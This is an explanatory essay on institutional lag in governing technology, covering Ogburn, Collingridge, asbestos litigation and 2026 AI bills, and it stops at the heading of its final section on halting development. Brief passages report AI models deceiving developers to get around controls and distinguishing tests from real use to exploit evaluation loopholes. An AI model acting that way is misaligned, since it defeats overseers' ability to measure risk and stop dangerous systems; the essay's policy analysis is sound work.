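# Institutional lag in governing fast-moving technology: why legislatures and regulators absorb shocks rather than halt development

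## What institutional lag is and how it is measured

Institutional lag is the time between a technology's first serious effects and an enforced rule that addresses them. Railways, cars and the internet all spread before legislatures had written much law for them, and artificial intelligence (AI) is following a similar course. During the lag, governments mostly absorb the shock, adjusting to the disruption through courts, existing programmes, contracts and minor rules while the technology keeps developing.

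The delay has four stages. First, someone in government has to recognise the harm. Next, a legislature, or an agency that already holds the power, has to decide that a rule is needed. Officials then have to write it, which in the United States usually means rulemaking, the procedure an agency follows to issue binding rules under a power given by statute. Finally, an inspector, a prosecutor or a court has to enforce it. It matters which stage is slow, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Better evidence does little for a bill that is stalled only for lack of votes, and a hurried statute can have little effect for years if the detailed rules it depends on haven't been written.

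### Where the idea comes from

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the concept of "cultural lag" in 1922. He argued that machines and other material things usually change first, and that the customs and laws for living with them change later, after a period of maladjustment. His main case was compensation for American workers hurt on the job. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue and show that the employer was negligent, which was tolerable when most work happened on farms and in small workshops. Railways and factories then caused many more injuries, while judges gave employers strong defences, such as that a fellow worker had caused the accident. No state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, but forty did by 1920. Ogburn judged that the country had needed such laws from some point between 1850 and 1870, and put the lag at about half a century.

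Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, so ignorance of the remedy does not explain the later part of that delay. Ogburn attributed it to the fact that most state legislatures met only every two years, and that society as a whole had to agree to a change that one class, the workers, needed. Courts also struck down early statutes in Maryland, Montana and New York.

Ogburn mostly described friction, but in 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a reason why even an alert government would be stuck. Early on, a government can still change a technology's course but does not know what to change. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One of his examples was the car, whose design was easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air pollution. The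 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bind for AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench a measure that does not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The severity of Collingridge's dilemma depends on the risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article that tests the dilemma against later decades, finds that control tends to catch up when people already understand how the harm occurs. For example, a new engine still burns fuel and emits familiar pollutants, and regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before making manufacturers clean them up. The article finds control harder when the mechanism of harm is newly discovered, when the risk depends on how people react to the technology, or when a capability is too broad and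 loosely defined to pin down. General-purpose AI arguably fits all three descriptions, so the record on air pollution offers limited reassurance about governing it.

The "pacing problem" adds a claim about speed. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts are if anything slowing down, so a growing gap leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others with no meaningful oversight. Adam Thierer, an advocate of light regulation, wrote in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) that Collingridge's dilemma is in a sense just a restatement of the pacing problem. But the dilemma would hold even for a technology that advanced slowly and steadily, as long as people came to depend on it before they saw the harm.

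It is harder to establish that the gap is growing than that it exists. The evidence compares curves such as the growth of computing power with slower lawmaking and litigation, but these have no common unit. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) had already objected to the picture of a race because it assumes that law and technology each stand at some measurable stage of progress. She still accepted the more modest point that new technology regularly creates legal problems.

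### The default rule

How a regulatory delay affects a technology depends on the default rule, meaning what happens if the government does nothing. A company may not sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, so a two-year delay keeps the drug off the market for two years. Most software needs no approval, so a two-year delay in regulating it lets the developer sell it unhindered for two years.

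When a technology needs no licence, a government that waits to regulate it is in effect permitting it, and companies know that this default benefits them. The legal scholar Chander recounts an argument over the "Internet of Things", everyday objects with a network connection. Privacy advocates wanted the United States government to impose legal requirements on the companies involved. IBM's answer was "Wait and see."

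AI models in the United States fall under the permissive default, so a developer needs no general federal licence to train or release one. Laws on fraud, negligence and discrimination still apply to what people do with a model, but they do not require the developer to wait. A halt, meaning a legally binding stop to development, therefore needs new law. That law has to pass every veto point, a stage at which one person or body, such as a committee chair or a president, can stop a proposal. Each veto point makes a halt less likely, even if nobody there has a view on AI.

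Once a halt was in force, the same veto points would instead protect it from repeal, although a pause with a fixed end date would lapse unless Congress acted again.

When new technology is allowed by default, delay in regulating it also changes the politics. Karanai Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, describes firms that choose a business for which the law is unclear or hostile, grow as fast as they can, and then get their customers to lobby for them. Margan calls this the "too-big-to-ban" model, or "Travis's law", after Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber. Licensing entrenches firms in a different way. Exempting existing drugs or pesticides from stricter approval rules can make sense, but it gives their makers an advantage over newcomers and a reason to defend that advantage, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* points out. An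 AI licensing law that exempted models already on sale would presumably do the same for their developers.

### Eight generations behind

Suppose a rule takes 48 months from proposal to application, and developers release a new generation of models every six months. By the time the rule applies, the technology is eight generations (48 ÷ 6) past the models its drafters knew. Both intervals are illustrative. The calculation also understates the lag, because it leaves out the time the government took to notice the harm and settle on a response before proposing the rule.

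It ignores the content of the rule. A duty to report serious accidents within a fixed number of days can apply to a model eight generations later much as it did to the original. Rules tied to a particular figure are the ones that become outdated, and this can happen even when technology changes slowly. The introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives the example of American ozone law. Congress tied the requirements for meeting the ozone standard to the standard itself and made no allowance for changes to it, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically.

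Europe has examples of both kinds. The European Union's AI Act, as proposed in April 2021, had no provisions for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and legislators had to draft a new chapter. They imposed extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations), a threshold that could easily become outdated as training methods change. Italy responded to ChatGPT within about 120 days of its launch, according to *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, an online research post. It could do so because it used the General Data Protection Regulation, an older European law on personal data that isn't tied to any generation of chatbots.

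General wording has limits too. Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow a new technology into four kinds, and only one is the lack of a special law. In the other three, a rule exists, but it is unclear how it applies, it covers too much or too little, or the premise behind it no longer holds. She doubts that "technology-neutral" drafting can prevent these problems, and looks instead to agencies, courts and law-reform bodies to keep adjusting the rules. A general rule can therefore stay in force through eight generations while its requirements become steadily less clear.

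### Where the clock starts and stops

Measuring lag requires choosing a start and an end, and both choices involve judgement. Ogburn had no accident statistics for 1870, so he took a death rate of roughly one per thousand workers from 1913 data and applied it to the 3.5 million men in industrial jobs in 1870. This gave 3,500 deaths a year, which he judged enough to call for compensation laws. Someone who set the threshold at 10,000 deaths would date the start later and find a shorter lag.

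The end date of the lag is no more certain than the start date. Alabama softened the employers' defences by statute in 1885. If that counts as the response, the lag falls from about fifty years to somewhere between fifteen and thirty-five. Ogburn did not count it because such laws left most of the injured with little or nothing. In New York, insurers paid in about one of every eight reported injuries. His decision seems right, but it is a judgement about the quality of the law rather than a measurement of time. The sociologist C. Wright Mills later criticised the concept of cultural lag in general for presenting opinions about what ought to have changed as statements about time.

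John Bagby and Nizan Packin use two different endpoints for regulatory lag in two 2020 publications. *Closing the “RegLag” Between Prospective Regulated Activity and Regulation*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, measures the lag from the start of an activity to the moment a response "is announced or adopted". The abstract of their paper *Closing the RegTech Lag Between Prospective Regulated Activity and Regulation* measures it until an "effective regulatory response". Years of rule-writing and enforcement can lie between those points.

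The most concrete attempt to measure lag for AI is *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, which counts days from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. It gives 120 days for Italy's response, 258 until China enacted rules on generative AI, 334 until President Biden's executive order, and 373 until the EU finalised the AI Act. These figures measure the time to different kinds of action. Italy applied an existing law. The executive order mostly directed federal agencies to act, and the next president revoked it. The EU figure runs to the political deal of December 2023, which came before formal adoption and well before companies had to comply.

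The starting point is also doubtful. A product launch is convenient because it has a date, but it is not a harm. Europe's lag was eleven years if measured from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off much of the modern work on AI. If only the decision to propose a law counts, Europe acted nineteen months before ChatGPT was released.

There is no agreed definition of adequate AI regulation, which the post treats as one of the most important gaps in the field. The well-known indices count laws, strategies and frameworks. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation whom the post cites, would rather measure whether the original problem has shrunk. Banking supervisors did something similar when they turned "banks should be safe" into auditable capital requirements, but AI has no equivalent. Until it does, a lag given in years or days means little unless the events that mark its start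 and end are also given.

### Late, waiting or unwilling

A government that has considered a rule and decided against it is not lagging. Its decision may be a bad mistake, but a faster procedure would only have produced the same decision sooner. Packin and Bagby blur this distinction when they list Congress's "disinclination to regulate" among the causes of lag, alongside missing legal powers and rivalry between agencies. Unlike missing powers, which get in the way of a decision, disinclination can itself be a decision not to regulate.

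Some delay is also deliberate. Karanai Margan regards it as constructive when regulators plan to wait, because they want to see whether a technology will last and avoid stifling it early, and reserves the term "pacing problem" for unreasonable lag.

It is often difficult to tell from outside whether a legislature or regulator is lagging or has decided not to act. A recorded vote against a bill, a veto or a published decision not to regulate is good evidence of refusal. When a bill dies in committee, the committee's members may have opposed it, run out of time or preferred to wait, and the record can look the same in each case. Years without a federal AI statute are therefore weak evidence, on their own, that Congress is slow.

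The word "moratorium" causes a separate confusion because it has two nearly opposite meanings in AI policy. It can mean a pause, which is a binding, temporary stop to AI development. It can also mean a state-law moratorium, which bans American states from making or enforcing AI laws and leaves developers free to continue. A company could consistently lobby for the ban on state laws and against the pause.

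People who agree that the law lags behind technology still disagree about what governments should do. Some want governments to leave AI to existing law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes this view and rejects the assumption that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. Supporters of incremental oversight want governments to add duties such as reporting, testing and audits in steps while development continues. Others want governments to halt development until the rules exist.

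## The case for leaving new technology to existing law

People who would leave AI to existing law expect courts to apply the ordinary rules on injury, fraud, contract and crime as soon as a new technology hurts someone. They think a special statute is likely to do more damage than it prevents. If they are right, much of what looks like institutional lag is harmless, because the rules that matter are already in force.

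Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, sets out the legal argument in *Law Proofing the Future*. The policy version is "permissionless innovation", which lets people try out new technologies and business models by default and has government deal with any problems afterwards. The opposing precautionary principle requires developers to show first that an invention will do no harm. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance, though he accepts exceptions.

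### The argument from general law

The argument starts from how much existing law already covers. American defamation law, for example, requires that the defendant published a false and damaging statement with some degree of fault, usually at least negligence. It has never required a human author, so it can cover statements like ChatGPT's false one that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, even though few people had ever thought about libel by machine. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia libel case over a telephone directory that misprinted a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same reasoning, an AI developer is liable if a defective design caused the false statement, or if the company learns of the statement and keeps publishing it. He also treats fake countdown timers and hidden pre-ticked boxes on websites as deception, which the law of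 fraud and the Federal Trade Commission Act already forbid.

Accidents are harder for existing law to handle, and Dickinson admits that their cause can be hard to find when AI is involved. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, nobody may be able to say whether the code, the training data or some interaction between parts was at fault. Courts could respond with strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay without proof that it was careless. They could also use *res ipsa loquitur*, which presumes negligence when an accident is of a kind that normally happens only through carelessness, unless the defendant shows otherwise. In the litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, a court let the claims proceed even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify a specific software bug.

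Courts have these tools, but the choice between them has large consequences. Requiring AI developers to pay for every physical injury their systems cause would change the industry as much as many statutes would, and judges would make that rule case by case, perhaps differently in each state.

Dickinson would still rather leave this to judges, because a judge looks back at a known accident while a legislature has to guess at future ones. He borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek the idea that useful knowledge is scattered among individuals, who often cannot state it until they face a choice. To write a good rule for self-driving cars, legislators would need to understand the sensors, how people in different towns drive, and how much risk they accept. He compares this to the problem of alcohol, where researchers have studied moderate drinking for about a century and still disagree about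 whether it is harmful. This is a strong objection to detailed rules that try to strike the best trade-off for everyone, but a much weaker one to a law that makes companies disclose what they already know, since such a law would reduce the legislators' ignorance.

Legislators who know little about a technology tend to ask the industry, which is one way early statutes come to protect incumbents. Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. When a property developer funded a ballot initiative on privacy, legislators rushed through their own bill to forestall it, and industry lobbyists helped soften the wording. Large firms could absorb the compliance costs more easily than small ones. Dickinson grants that the act expanded users' rights.

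Statutes can also outlast the conditions that prompted them. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 against hackers who broke into sensitive computer systems, and the act made it an offence to "exceed" one's authorised access. In 1996 Congress extended it to practically every machine on the internet. Once most office workers had computers, an employee who checked personal email against company policy was arguably breaking a federal anti-hacking law. Lower courts disagreed for years about how broadly to read the wording. The Supreme Court chose a narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons. It held, by six votes to three, that misusing information one is entitled to see does not violate the act.

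Dickinson is right that the act drifted far from its purpose. But his remedy is general wording that judges interpret, and this act's wording was too general. Judges took 25 years from the 1996 amendment to settle what it meant. The act's history seems to be better evidence against vague criminal offences than against laws about a particular technology.

If early statutes are usually mistakes, a slow legislature is an advantage. In an essay for The Bridge (2018), Thierer wrote that many advocates of innovation will see the pacing problem as more of a "pacing benefit", and he broadly agreed with them. He added that some new technologies could do enough harm to need some oversight.

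### Printing, elevators and comics

Dickinson finds the same pattern in older technologies, where people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church at first praised the printing press as a "divine art". After Protestant reformers began using it, the Church required approval before publication and drew up an index of forbidden books. The English Crown licensed printers and appointed censors in the name of public order. The case shows that rulers can claim to protect the public while protecting their own power. It is weak evidence about the merits of a slow legislature, because the Church and the Crown could act without one.

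Elevators are a closer match because the danger was physical. Elisha Otis demonstrated his safety brake in New York in 1854 by having an assistant cut the rope above him. Three years later a department store installed the first passenger elevator, then removed it because customers refused to ride. When accidents came to court, judges mostly applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care. Legislatures added detailed statutes anyway, and some had little to do with safety. New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

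So general law could handle a new machine, and some of the special statutes were silly. But others required safety clutches and automatic doors, and Dickinson offers no injury figures to show that people would have been as safe without these requirements. General law also had a gap. In 1895 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with the company.

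The comic book scare fits his account of panic best. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for juvenile delinquency, a Senate subcommittee held hearings, and publishers adopted a restrictive code to avoid regulation. The code constrained American comics for decades. But the damage came from the threat of a law, so slow lawmaking did little to protect the publishers.

Examples of exaggerated fears do not show how often fears are exaggerated. The workplace accidents that Ogburn studied are evidence against relying on existing law, because the general law was part of the problem.

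### Asbestos

Leaving a technology to the courts means somebody has to be hurt first, then prove who was responsible and find a defendant with enough money to pay. Asbestos, a mineral fibre that builders and shipyards used for insulation, was a test of all three conditions.

The Fifth Circuit's federal appeals decision in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973) includes a history of what manufacturers could have known about the dangers of asbestos. In 1924 an English researcher reported asbestosis, an irreversible lung disease, in a person who had woven asbestos for twenty years. By the mid-1930s doctors universally accepted the hazard, and in 1938 the US Public Health Service urged precautions in textile factories. Clarence Borel was an insulation worker for 33 years, starting in 1936, and in that time no manufacturer warned insulation workers of the danger. He sued in 1969,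 lost a lung to surgery in 1970 and died before the trial. The jury set damages at $79,436.

The appeals court upheld the verdict for his widow in 1973. The suit was one of the earliest successful product suits over asbestos, and the ruling came 49 years after the English report and nearly 40 after the hazard became common medical knowledge.

The case supports Dickinson in one respect, because the judges did not need an asbestos statute. They used general product law to hold manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and to require them to test their products. They also dealt with a causation problem like the one he expects from AI. Every exposure adds to the damage, so nobody could tell which company's dust had made Borel ill. The courts made six companies jointly liable, so his widow could collect the full amount from any of them.

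But that body of law had also arrived late. The jury found four of the six companies negligent, but it also found Borel negligent, and the verdict for his widow rested on strict liability. The Texas Supreme Court did not adopt that rule for injuries from defective products until 1967. An insulation worker who sued ten years earlier might well have lost.

Asbestosis is also a problem for anyone who wants to wait for demonstrated harm, because it usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. A 1945 survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards found only three cases and concluded that the work was relatively safe, but 95 percent of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years. In 1965, Selikoff and his colleagues reported signs of the disease in almost half of the 1,522 insulation workers' union members they studied.

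Then defendants began to run out of money. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, counts about 730,000 claimants and more than $70 billion in costs through 2002. Claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar, and the rest went to legal and related costs. The lawsuits had driven 66 companies into bankruptcy protection by the end of 2002, according to *Asbestos Injury Payouts Reach $70 Billion*, a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times. RAND's economist warned that he might have missed some bankruptcies, and the economist Michelle White puts the number at 85. The American Academy of Actuaries (2003) explains that as the first defendants became unable to pay their share, lawyers named others. The Reuters report puts the total number of companies named at more than 8,400.

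A limit on what a company can pay also weakens its reason to be careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $100 million. Spending $1 billion to remove the risk would be worthwhile for society, but the company would be spending ten times its expected loss. Liability insurance would narrow this gap only if insurers were willing to sell enough of it.

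Regulators might not have done better with asbestos. Federal health officials had good evidence of harm by 1938, but the exposure limit that a group of industrial hygienists proposed in 1947 was only a recommendation.

### Narrow statutes and the condition behind the view

Supporters of general law reply that legislatures can fill a specific, proven gap with a narrow statute. Dickinson accepts legal change that is "rare, modest, and general". Thierer and Wilt, in a checklist also titled *Permissionless Innovation*, allow targeted laws against clear, catastrophic, immediate and irreversible harm. They would also review existing laws periodically and repeal, within two years, any that nobody can still justify. This would partly solve the problem of statutes that outlast their reasons.

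Asbestos was a specific, proven gap by 1938, but Borel kept working for another 31 years without a warning from any manufacturer. A legislature slow enough to block bad statutes will probably also be slow to pass good, narrow ones. Supporters can hardly count the delay as a benefit and then rely on Congress to act promptly when the exception applies.

They also disagree about how much liability should remain. Thierer defends Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from most liability for what their users post, and he and Wilt suggest in their checklist that makers of 3-D printers and some robots get limited immunity when other people misuse their products. Dickinson criticises Section 230 for giving online firms a special rule that offline firms lack. If AI developers had a similar immunity, people harmed by someone else's use of a model could sue only that user, who might be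 untraceable or have no money.

This position depends on harm being reversible or compensable. Thierer partly acknowledges this when he says precaution can be justified if the harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He says precaution generally makes no sense for harms that are distant or have an unclear timeline. Asbestosis was physical and irreversible, but it took decades to appear, so an official who followed these criteria in 1936 could have decided to wait.

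Whether a court can still provide a remedy once the harm appears therefore seems a better test than immediacy. A remedy requires a victim or family able to sue, a company they can identify and enough money to pay them. Courts can usually provide one for a false statement about a mayor, and for most car accidents. They could not do so for an epidemic that someone started with an AI system's help, so even a supporter of permissionless innovation has reason to want a law beforehand.

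## The case for building oversight step by step

A law passed before harm occurs does not have to be a ban. Supporters of incremental oversight would start with reporting, testing and audits, which a legislature could plausibly require now, and would have the government hire technical staff who can understand the results. These measures might prevent some harm directly, but much of the case for them is that each makes later decisions faster or better informed, including a decision to stop a dangerous model.

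### Acting on incomplete evidence

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they describe companies that faced the evidence dilemma and acted anyway. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted on much weaker evidence than a court would need to award damages.

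A government can act on weak evidence if its mistakes would do little harm. A reporting requirement that proves unnecessary takes up some staff time at companies, while an unnecessary halt deprives people of whatever the technology would have delivered in the meantime. Reporting and testing also produce the missing evidence, so a legislature that starts with them should know more when it considers stronger measures.

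The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor arrive at similar measures from a more sceptical starting point. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when models improve quickly. Experts disagree deeply about what comes next, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help under most forecasts. They call the aim resilience, which roughly means the ability to limit harm when it occurs and recover from it. Their suggestions include reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose policies that confine powerful AI to a few developers, partly because a failure at one of them would affect everyone.

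Resilience works best against frequent, fairly small harms, because people can learn from each one. It offers less protection against a first catastrophe. Slow adoption also matters less in that case, because an attack with a dangerous model might require only one user, whereas mass unemployment would require millions of employers to adopt AI.

### Soft law

Marchant argued that technology is outrunning the law. His *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) proposes filling the gap with soft law, meaning standards, guidelines and voluntary commitments that courts don't directly enforce. Fifteen years earlier, some people in discussions he took part in had insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but the United States still had no nanotechnology-specific law when he wrote the paper. Guidelines can apply across borders, and their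 drafters can easily abandon the ones that fail.

His best example is stem cell research. Researchers who want to publish in the leading journals have to show that they followed agreed standards. Those who ignore the standards can damage their careers even if they break no law.

Most soft law for AI has nothing comparable behind it. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 programmes and checked each against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. The more effective approaches had some credible form of indirect enforcement, and people saw them as legitimate. Marchant also concedes that guidelines work better when all companies gain by following them, for example because their products then work together. It is harder to get a company to give up profitable ways of manipulating its users.

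AI developers do not need a journal editor's approval to release a product to customers. Soft law may still help prepare for binding law. A court can treat a well-established industry standard as the measure of reasonable care and hold a company liable for departing from it, and a legislature can copy the standard into a statute.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies think it is time to take that second step. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, they called recent voluntary transparency commitments a step forward, but noted that the companies decide how far these go. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

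### How one step shortens the next

The incremental measures work on different stages of regulatory delay.

Incident reports help institutions recognise problems sooner. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that covers "critical safety incidents", in July 2026. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office, says these include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. They also include cases outside a designed test where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Outsiders might never learn of such deception unless the company had to disclose it. The bill opened its reporting channel to the public but gave whistleblowers no protection, as the LessWrong post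 *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. This omission matters because employees are often the first to know about an incident.

A known incident can quickly affect a draft law. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted by late August to add language on containing models to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Incident reporting would help less with harms that appear slowly, as asbestosis does.

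Tests and audits are meant to help legislators decide on later oversight. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would set up a federal testing programme to give them "empirical data, lessons, and insights". A standing office should also speed up rulemaking, because its staff would already know the subject when Congress gave them a new power.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes an explicit order for building oversight. Federal agencies would first have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners inside the companies would then check the safeguards, as bank supervisors do in banks, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. The scale has to come first because examiners need a standard to check the safeguards against.

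Suppose, using invented figures, that recognizing a problem takes 24 months, deciding to act takes 24, writing the rules takes 18 and starting enforcement takes 6, for a total of 72 months. If incident reports cut recognition to 6 months and an experienced office cuts the writing to 9, the total falls to 45. Deciding still takes 24 of those months, and better evidence would shorten that step only if it won votes.

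### Trigger conditions and the power to stop a model

Trigger conditions are meant to remove that remaining delay. The legislature decides in advance what would justify an intervention and who may order it. When a condition is met, an official can act without a new vote. Legislators may also find it easier to agree on the terms before anyone knows which company will be subject to them.

Two proposals published on 19 November 2026 follow this approach. One is Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which provides for independent evaluation, corrective orders and an Office of AI Security. She released a summary that day, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service. The July version shows how the parts could fit together. It set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European Union's figure. Outside evaluators would judge whether a developer had reduced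 catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. An "imminent catastrophic risk" would require a referral to the evaluators and allow the Commerce Department to suspend or restrict the model by emergency order. Corrective orders would presumably let officials intervene before that point.

The other proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have released in outline. It would require developers of the most capable models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations, and would let states set stronger rules. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, also describes "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" when the danger is serious and immediate.

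Both proposals therefore include a limited power to halt within a system of incremental oversight. An emergency order would be legally binding, like a pause, but it would apply to a particular model rather than the whole industry. By default, developers could proceed until an official intervened.

Such a power changes where the veto points are. Opponents of a halt would otherwise have to win at only one stage of the legislative process, but now they have to persuade the responsible official not to act, get a court to block the order, or have Congress take the power away. The official's reluctance then becomes the main obstacle, particularly if the law says "may" act rather than "must".

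Stopping a model also has to be technically possible. A separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to have a "kill switch" and allow the Department of Homeland Security to order its use in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A switch would work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it would do little once thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

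The wording of the trigger matters even more. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post from the Bureau of AI, argues that an emergency power is of little use unless people know what evidence activates it and have tested the shutdown procedure. The July version of the FRONTIER Act seems open to this criticism. It defined an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which adds almost nothing to the word "imminent". An official could invoke the power on thin evidence, or avoid using it by saying that the danger was not yet impending.

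A precise trigger, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, would leave less room for argument. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous model could score below the trigger. A law would probably need both measurable conditions that oblige an official to act and a general power to address dangers that the tests miss.

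### Audits without methods, thresholds that age

The incremental view assumes that the early steps work well enough to support the later ones. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, questions this assumption in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. The institute regards the blueprint's list of obligations as a sequence with unstated prerequisites. The audits, severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports in the blueprint all rely on methods that do not yet exist.

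The same difficulty affects the FRONTIER Act's July benchmark. To decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, an evaluator would have to estimate both, and there is no accepted way to estimate that risk. Supporters can reply that auditors develop methods by auditing. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, in comments published on Capitol Releases, called federal third-party evaluation "a very good way to build capacity". That is a good reason to start audits early, but it doesn't make the first certificates proof of safety.

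Capacity also costs money. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, notes that the July bill gave nearly all its duties to a new under secretary of commerce but created that official's office only through a definition. A June draft had authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and special pay for technical experts. A new office without staff would do little to speed up rulemaking.

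Thresholds based on computing power have a different weakness, which is that they can miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose developers need half as much computation each year to reach a given capability. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations this year would take 5 × 10²⁵ next year, below the July bill's threshold, and about 10²⁵ after 3.3 years. The largest developers would remain covered as long as they kept training bigger models, but smaller firms could reach the same dangerous capability without triggering any duty. Bengio and colleagues add that more of the improvement now comes from techniques applied after the initial training run, so the size of that run is a poorer guide to what a model can do.

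The usual answer is to let an agency revise the threshold. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission that power, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act say their proposal can adapt as the technology changes. This should work if the agency has enough staff to notice when the threshold is out of date.

### Whether small steps delay larger ones

People who want a halt also object that a modest law may satisfy public demand, let legislators say they have dealt with AI, and give companies a mild regime to defend. Workplace injury law may be a precedent, since Alabama passed a modest statute decades before any general compensation law. Nobody can say whether such weak laws caused part of that delay, because the states might have moved just as slowly without them.

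A first step can also leave people less protected than before if a weak federal law displaces stronger state laws. For this reason, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft harmful on balance as written, despite calling it the best federal framework yet proposed.

Writing the next step into the law can reduce the risk. The testing bill of 2025 would require a detailed recommendation to Congress for permanent federal oversight within 360 days, with options including licensing and a new agency. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants far stronger measures, praises this provision in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. A deadline gives Congress an occasion to return to the subject. An automatic trigger is a stronger safeguard against complacency, because Congress could still ignore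 the recommendation.

Small steps are also not certain to be easier to enact. In June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the existing federal AI standards office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But the FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records, and the SAFE AI Act was only an outline in November. An emergency power may attract as much opposition as a stand-alone halt if companies expect officials to use it.

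### What European experts expect

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked European specialists about both speed and restriction. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that maps disagreement among experts instead of seeking consensus. They invited 203 people in 2024 and received answers from 29, of whom 22 took part in the first round and 19 in the second. Most came from universities, think tanks and EU institutions. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

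In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. 46% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that governments would severely restrict larger and more capable models for safety reasons within a few years, while 41% were neutral and 9% thought it likely. Yet 48% considered such restrictions desirable, twice the share that considered them undesirable.

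With 22 respondents, 46% is only ten people. The survey also came before the model incidents and American bills of 2026, so it is a weak guide to what governments will do now. Its findings on what keeps a law effective are probably less dated. In the second round, 84% rated enforcement resources as important for keeping the AI Act up to date, and 78% said the same of amending it through secondary rules, but only 61% did for a technology-neutral definition of AI. Eighty percent rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, and one respondent complained that developers in Britain had promised early access for testing but not provided it.

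## The case for halting development until rules exist

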